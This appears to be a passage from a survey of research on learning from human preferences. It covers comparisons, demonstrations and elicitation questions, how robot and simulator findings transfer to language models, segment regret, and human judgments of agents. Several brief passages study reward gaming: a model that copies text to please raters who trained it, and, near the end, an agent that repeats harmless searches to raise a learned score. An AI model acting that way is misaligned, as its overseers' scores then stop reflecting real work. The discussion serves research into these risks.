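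In both studies, comparisons were useful after demonstrations. Most of the answers that Ouyang's labelers ranked came from models already trained on demonstrations, so many were probably reasonable attempts. Shaikh and colleagues found that comparisons helped more once the model had learned from the examples.

DITTO also depends on the kind of general training that Ouyang and colleagues studied. It started from a version of Mistral that could already follow instructions. When the researchers gave the examples to a version without that training, either in a prompt or as training data, its outputs beat DITTO's in only about 10% of comparisons. They suspect that a handful of examples cannot teach both a person's style and how to follow instructions. A company could therefore use many people's comparisons to build a generally useful model, which each user could then adapt with a few examples.

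### Questions, labels and written descriptions

People can also describe what they want in words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared writing descriptions with labelling examples and with answering a language model's questions. In its preregistered experiments, 388 people each used one method on one of three text tasks for up to five minutes.

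After using their method, participants in one group said which of 16 articles they would like to read. Another group judged whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in 28 situations, and a third judged whether 54 strings looked like well-formed email addresses. GPT-4 used what each person had written or answered to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each item. If it gave "yes" a probability of 20% and the person said no, it scored 0.8. The main measure was the improvement over GPT-4's score without the person's input, averaged over the five minutes, so it favoured methods that worked quickly.

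GPT-4 asked questions in three formats: new examples to label, yes-or-no questions and open-ended questions. A revised version of the paper by Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) reports these results:

| Task | Open-ended questions compared with written descriptions | Question formats significantly better than no input |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing articles | Questions better | All three |
| Judging theft | About equal | All three |
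| Checking email addresses | Questions better | New examples only |

Open-ended questions led on email addresses, but they could have outperformed written descriptions without helping much, because the descriptions made GPT-4's predictions there slightly worse than no input at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People may know their own taste in articles well enough to describe it but have only a vague idea of the rules they use to recognise an email address.

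That result also depended on the model making the predictions. When the researchers gave the same transcripts to a newer model, GPT-4o, open-ended questions still did significantly better than the alternatives for articles but fell behind for email addresses. In one case, a participant said that an address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4o interpreted the first answer too literally and predicted a rejection, while GPT-4 predicted correctly.

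For articles, open-ended questions also did significantly better than having people label existing articles, whether the researchers chose those articles at random or for variety. They tested labelling only for articles because they had no ready supply of examples for moral judgments or email addresses, so the study cannot show whether questions would also do better than labels on those tasks.

The timing of the measurement mattered too. At the end of the five minutes, questions still generally did better than the other methods, but the differences were not always significant, so some of their advantage was speed. The researchers also excluded the time GPT-4 took to produce its questions, although a real user would have to wait for them.

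Participants overestimated how well they had described their wishes. People who had written descriptions rated how well those descriptions covered their preferences at an average of 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the articles and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread scenarios, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Participants generally found labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions less mentally demanding than writing a description.

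Simulated participants were a good substitute for people on only some of the tasks. When GPT-4 answered the questions in the role of an invented person, the methods that did well for articles and email addresses were generally the ones that had done well with real people. The simulation did not predict the human results for moral judgments, so a researcher who used it to choose a method for that task could choose the wrong one.

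### Newer ways of combining methods

Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to ask informative questions, while Dou and Liu, in *TO-GATE*, train models to ask better ones. Better questions could change the result of comparing questioning with written descriptions, just as better pairs can change the result of comparing pairwise choices with demonstrations.

In *From Weights to Words* (2026), participants pick one of two options. After each choice, the model proposes an interpretation, for example that the participant values tradition, which the participant can adjust before continuing. The researchers use the same procedure for films and dilemmas, which makes it easier to see whether its benefit depends on the topic.

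They evaluate the method partly on pairs where it and a simpler model disagree. This is an efficient way to tell which model is better, but it exaggerates the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 10% of pairs and one is right on 70% of those, its overall accuracy is only 4 percentage points higher.

In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), some participants choose answers that suit an invented person described on a card, and others choose answers that suit themselves. Comparing the two groups could help show whether a method works better for an assigned goal than for people's own preferences. However, participants use pairwise comparisons both to teach the system and to test it, so the same test could favour comparisons in a study that compared them with written examples as ways of teaching.

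*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) also assigns participants a role. They imagine being a project manager and say which of two emails they would rather have AI help with. The role gives everyone the same context, but it means they aren't judging emails from their own lives, where they would know the recipient and their own habits.

The way people want to teach a model may also change with what they are doing. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), three people used a system for six or seven sessions on their own tasks, including a pastry curriculum and a long letter to a friend. Several of their preferences about how the system should consult them settled by the second session. But two of the people later changed how finished a sketch had to be before they wanted to respond to it, because this depended on what the sketch represented. Three people are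 too few to show how common this is, but the result suggests that even a system for one person may need different methods for different tasks.

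## Do results from robots and simulators carry over to language models?

Much of the evidence on how people teach machines comes from grids, robot arms and driving simulators, but the most influential use of reward learning is training language models. To apply that evidence to text, a researcher needs an argument like this one:

1. The formal problem is the same, because in both cases an algorithm infers a reward from people's choices.
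2. People make those choices in the same way.
3. Whatever made one method win on the robot is also present in the text task.
4. Success means the same thing on both tasks.
5. Therefore, the method that won on the robot will also win on text.

The claim that the formal problem is the same has the best support, because researchers have already moved one method from robots to text.

### From video clips to written answers

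In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games using people's comparisons of paired video clips, each one or two seconds long. One neural network learned a reward function from these comparisons, assuming that people compare the clips' partial returns (the sum of rewards within each clip), and another learned to maximise that reward. New clips came from the agent's latest attempts, so people were judging its current behaviour.

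Contractors read one or two sentences about each task, then took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 answers per task did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, the agent improved a good deal on most games but did not always match one trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward, using 900 of their own answers given in less than an hour.

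Even within Atari, the value of human answers depended on the game. On Qbert, the machine trained on human answers failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, human answers worked better than the true score because people rewarded progress towards overtaking before the car had passed anyone. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the differences.

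Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues, who included three members of the 2017 team, applied the method to GPT-2. They still collected choices, fitted a reward and trained the model to earn it, but they made several changes:

- They started from a model that could already write fluently, and built the reward model from the same network. The 2017 machines had started from random behaviour.
- They penalised the model for moving away from its starting point.
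- They showed people four texts at a time instead of two, to get more answers' worth of information from each reading of the prompt.
- They gave each finished text a single score, whereas the 2017 method added up rewards over a clip.

The penalty works like this:

training reward = learned reward − w × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

Here w sets the strength of the penalty. If w is 0.1 and training has made a text 100 times as likely, the text loses 0.46 points. In tasks about style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, so the raters only had to judge the style. A robot that starts from random movements has no good behaviour to stay close to, so it has to learn more from people's answers.

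The formal problem carried over to language models, but the amount of data did not. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 choices to teach a style and 60,000 to teach summarising. The figure for style is close to the 5,500 used for an Atari game, so the amount of data differed more between the two text tasks than between style and Atari. These are the amounts the researchers collected, not the minimum needed, though for style, 20,000 choices worked no better than 5,000.

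The 2017 study's warning against collecting all the answers at the start of training also carried over to only one of the text tasks. When Christiano and colleagues did this in simulations, the machine learned only part of the reward. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues compared early answers with answers collected throughout training. People preferred the model with continuing feedback 71% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts, but only 50% and 52% of the time for the two style tasks. One explanation that fits all these results is that early answers go out of date when training greatly changes what the machine does, and a style task that needs little data may not change it enough.

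### Segment regret without a reward model

The premise that people answer in the same way is harder to test. Both teams chose comparisons partly because people struggled to give consistent scores, so that difficulty seems to occur with both text and clips. But researchers also need to know what people are comparing when they choose. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues found that segment regret predicted choices better than partial return, and they suggested applying it to deep learning. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) did so.

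Their derivation uses the advantage of an action, which is its regret with the sign reversed. Leaving out discounting (counting later rewards for less), it goes as follows:

1. A person tends to pick the clip whose actions have the higher total advantage. The log odds of picking clip A over clip B are A's total minus B's.
2. Suppose the machine also earns a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied, a standard assumption known as maximum entropy. The advantage of an action then equals α × ln(the probability that the best policy takes it). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and α sets the size of the bonus.
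3. Put this expression in place of each advantage in step 1. The log odds now depend only on how likely the best policy is to take the actions in each clip.
4. Train a policy to make people's actual choices as likely as possible under this formula.

This trains the policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Suppose α is 1 and the policy gives the two actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the two in clip B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying each pair gives 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, so the predicted odds that the person picks A are 4 to 1. If the person does pick A, training makes A's actions more likely relative to B's.

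When a person compares two answers to the same prompt, each answer is a clip with one action, and both start from the same point. Hejna and colleagues show that, in this special case, their own method becomes direct preference optimisation, which DITTO uses. The regret theory of choice, first supported on a grid with a yellow van, therefore leads to a method already in use for text. But the original derivation of direct preference optimisation did not use segment regret, so the method's success does not show that people judge answers by regret.

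*From r to Q\** (2024) treats each token in an answer (a word or part of a word) as a separate action. The original derivation of direct preference optimisation relies on an answer's value being equal to its reward. This isn't true of a single token, whose value also depends on the text that follows. The paper derives the method another way and shows that a language model's probabilities always describe the best behaviour under some reward. The result is mathematical and doesn't describe how people choose, since they still compare whole answers.

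#### How well the method works

Hejna and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two clips, and measurements of the robot's state as input, it did better than earlier methods on five of the six. When it learned from images, it did about as well on most tasks as the main competing method, which learns a reward first. It trained 1.6 times as fast as that method and needed less than a quarter of the parameters. But a computer generated the preferences from regret, so the experiment shows that the method works if people judge by regret, without testing whether they do.

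The researchers also used real human preferences on recordings of two simulated walking robots, with only 100 or 500 answers per dataset. Both rival methods in this table learn a reward first:

| Recordings | Contrastive Preference Learning | Preference IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, replay | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
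| Hopper, replay | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

The new method clearly led on one dataset and did much worse than both rivals on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences in the second dataset did not follow regret, because one person gave them using rules planned in advance. These recordings come from D4RL, a collection in which a machine can do well on some datasets with no information about the reward, so high scores on them are weak evidence for any theory of choice.

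### Why one-step answers cannot settle the matter

Many companies fine-tune language models by learning a reward model and then using reinforcement learning. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, derive this procedure from segment regret as well. An invented example shows how. A user says that their printer isn't working, and the model can either guess at a fix or ask which printer it is:

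| | Reward now | Most that later turns can add | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at a fix | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Ask which printer | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

The derivation has four steps:

1. Raters compare single answers to the same prompt, and an algorithm finds the scores that best explain their choices.
2. If raters judge by partial return, the algorithm learns the reward now, which puts the guess 4 points ahead. If they judge by regret, it learns the advantage, which puts the question 3 points ahead.
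3. Training then makes the model favour the answer with the highest score and ignores later turns. In technical terms, this sets the discount factor to zero.
4. If the score is a reward, ignoring later turns is a mistake, and the model makes a guess that costs the user 3 points over the whole conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already takes later turns into account, so choosing the highest score is correct.

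The program is the same in both cases, and only the interpretation of its scores changes. Knox and colleagues prefer the regret interpretation because it gives a reason for ignoring later turns, which developers had done without explanation.

Now suppose the conversation ends after one answer. The model can then earn at most 5, so the regret is 0 for the guess and 4 for the question. The guess is 4 points ahead under either theory, so with β at 1, both predict that 98% of raters will choose it. Partial return and segment regret always make the same prediction when both options start from the same point, run to the end and involve no chance.

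Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language-model training uses single-step decisions, where theories of how people choose largely agree. It therefore hardly matters for models trained this way whether the gridworld finding about regret carries over, and their success provides no evidence about which theory is right.

The difference matters again when an algorithm adds up scores over many steps. As in the delivery game, choices between clips of equal length don't show whether a constant has been added to every score. If that constant gives a loop back to the same place a positive total, a machine that maximises the total will repeat the loop forever, whereas it will head for the finish if every loop has a negative total.

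Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulations on small grids, using computer-generated choices based on regret. They compared adding up the learned scores with taking the action with the highest score. The two approaches performed differently in 75 simulations, and the sign of the highest-scoring loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, moved the constant towards its proper value but did not fully correct it.

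### Different tasks and different measures of success

The feature that decides a result with robots or simulators is often missing from language tasks, so the result may not carry over. Text favours demonstrations because writing avoids the awkward controls that spoil them on a robot arm, and because a language model can learn more from one example than the arm could. However, the gap between how people act and what they want can affect writing as well as driving.

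Switching from watching clips to reading text mostly affects comparisons. At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons of clips take between 35 minutes and an hour. Annotators in one study needed seven minutes to compare two long answers to a hard question, and at that rate 700 comparisons would take more than 80 hours. Raters of text also rely on length and confident wording, a habit with no obvious equivalent for a two-second clip of a robot.

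Christiano and colleagues' method for choosing clip length may be more useful to text researchers than the length itself. They found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, while judging time for longer clips grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers therefore aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range. Someone studying long documents could look for the equivalent length by timing readers on extracts of different lengths.

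Success also means something different in robotics than it does for language models. On most of the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues could check the learned behaviour against a known reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as perfect computer-generated answers to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was one task where human answers were better, apparently because people had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

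On the robot and simulator tasks, raters' mistakes tended to lower the machine's score. In a text study, the people who train a model often also judge it, so the same mistake can raise its score. For example, if raters wrongly trust copied sentences, a model that copies will do well in both training and the final test. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of raters who trained it.

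They did run one text experiment with a known reward. A program trained on Amazon reviews scored how positive each text was, and simulated raters always chose the most positive one. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the model learned nearly as well as it did with direct access to the score. The known reward lets researchers measure success in text as they do in Atari, but the experiment leaves out human raters, whose behaviour is the main reason to doubt that robot results apply to language models.

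### Which findings to expect to carry over

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that some human problems may appear in realistic settings, such as discussions about values, but not in video games, robotics or gridworlds. Language models could not yet hold such discussions, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the part of the machines. In their main example, two people debate a question while one of them lies, and a third person judges who is telling the truth.

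They list nine things to look for in a task. The experimenter should know the true answer, but a false one should be plausible. The debaters should know more than the judge, who should still be able to check some facts. A complete proof should be too long to fit in the debate, and cues such as tone of voice shouldn't reveal who is lying. There should be enough questions and participants to get a statistically significant result. Ideally the task would also be realistic, and it could test a known bias.

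Informal trials showed how hard it is to meet all of these requirements at once. In one, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or dog, while the judge could see only single pixels. This met most of the requirements, but it was unrealistic, and a judge could expose the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. A debate about theoretical computer science was more realistic, but the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. In a second debate, judges could ask questions, and all of them identified the liar. The failed debate resembles the delivery game, where participants who had misunderstood a rule could give careful but wrong answers.

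Irving and Askell also suggest that relative results may generalise better than absolute ones. An experiment might show that one debate format is better than another, even if it doesn't show that either will lead judges to the truth when the debaters are advanced machines. This is reasonable if the new setting makes both formats harder by a similar amount. But moving from a robot arm to text removes a difficulty that affects demonstrations much more than comparisons, so their ranking can reverse. A driving simulator can likewise distort one method more than another.

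Effect sizes are even less likely to carry over, because they can change while the ranking stays the same. The number of answers needed depends on what the system has already learned and how much information each answer adds, and it varied twelvefold between two tasks with the same language model.

Explanations of why a method wins are more likely to carry over to language models, as long as researchers check that the cause is present in the new task. The explanation for the endless Pong rallies, for example, is a reason to check how far training has moved a language model from the texts that people judged, but not to assume that every text task needs continuous feedback.

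Proofs carry over to language models wherever their assumptions hold. For example, the proof that volume removal gives its highest score to two identical trajectories is equally relevant to two identical answers, because it doesn't depend on movement. A proof that assumes people make no mistakes is as hard to apply to text as to robots.

Failures on simple tasks also deserve attention, because a method that fails on an easy task may fail for the same reason on a hard one. Irving and Askell similarly expect negative results to be easier to believe than positive ones, since they think the problem gets harder as machines become more capable. But a failure caused by an awkward keyboard or a confusing map is evidence only about tasks with the same flaw.

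### Judging agents that act over many steps

Language-model agents complete tasks by searching, clicking and using software tools. Like a robot, an agent produces a trajectory, so how people compare trajectories matters for language models too. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset of human preferences over multi-step behaviour by language models. More recent studies have collected human judgments of agents, but of different kinds.

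*PADMÉ* (2026) is the closest to the clip comparisons. Annotators compare two conversations between an agent and a user on a single named criterion. They are told that a conversation can fail the task and still be the better one. This separates how an agent works from whether it succeeds, a distinction that also matters in the segment-regret model. But because the researchers choose the criterion, the answers cannot show whether people would normally care more about how the agent works or whether it succeeds.

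Annotators can also open a list of the agent's tools and the policy it had to follow, though according to the instructions, most pairs do not require these documents. An annotator who doesn't open the policy might prefer an agent that broke it. Researchers could check for this by comparing answers from people who did and did not open the policy, or by requiring a random half to read it.

In *OSReward* (2026), annotators decide whether an agent using a computer completed its task. Three people judge each trajectory independently, and a further review settles disagreements. The human work took about 800 hours, including a second check of the hardest cases. Annotators judge the outcome of each trajectory on its own rather than choosing which of two they prefer.

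The researchers also discard runs spoiled by network failures or frozen programs, so that failures reflect the agent's performance. This is sensible for their purpose, but it removes cases where an agent makes good decisions but has bad luck. Like the grid with random tunnels that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, those cases would help to show whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) instead had annotators judge individual decisions about whether an agent should answer directly or first use a tool to get up-to-date information. They judged 1,864 trajectories at three timestamps each, or 5,592 cases, and their agreement was high (0.86, where 1 is perfect). The researchers kept only the 3,016 cases (54%) with a clear preference. People can evidently agree on many individual decisions, but this doesn't show how they would combine a long series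 of good and bad ones into a single preference.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses pairs of whole trajectories, but language models supply the labels. Three models score each trajectory from 1 to 5, and a separate round of judging directly compares the two trajectories in each pair to confirm which is better. Two people then check a sample of the pairs. The researchers balance the pairs for length and for the share of text devoted to tools, and include pairs in which style doesn't indicate which trajectory is better. These controls address a problem known from human raters, but the labels are still mainly evidence of what language models prefer.

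None of the four studies compares partial return with segment regret, so they neither confirm nor contradict the gridworld finding. To compare the two theories, an experimenter would have to show people runs that stop partway, because the theories agree when both runs start from the same point, involve no chance and reach the end.

Suppose an agent is planning a trip. It earns 5 points for a flight and 5 for a hotel, and each step costs 1 point. Participants see two runs after two steps. In one, the agent has booked the first flight it found, on a date when no hotel is available. In the other, it has compared dates and can book both the flight and the hotel in two more steps:

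| | Earned so far | Most it can still earn | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the first flight | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Compares dates | −2 | 8 | 0 |

Someone who judges by partial return will prefer the agent that booked the flight, and someone who judges by regret will prefer the one that compared dates. Participants would need to know that no hotel was available on the first date, or they might choose the agent that booked the flight by mistake. The experimenter could also ask half of them which agent has achieved more and the other half which has made better decisions, since changing the wording shifted some people's answers in the delivery game.

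The result would help developers who want to train agents on the sum of a learned score over many steps. If people judge by regret, the learned score is an advantage function, and the simulations on small grids suggest that using it as a reward is risky. An agent could gain points by repeating a harmless search instead of finishing the job. Developers could check for this before release by inserting unnecessary steps into a successful run and seeing whether the learned score rises.
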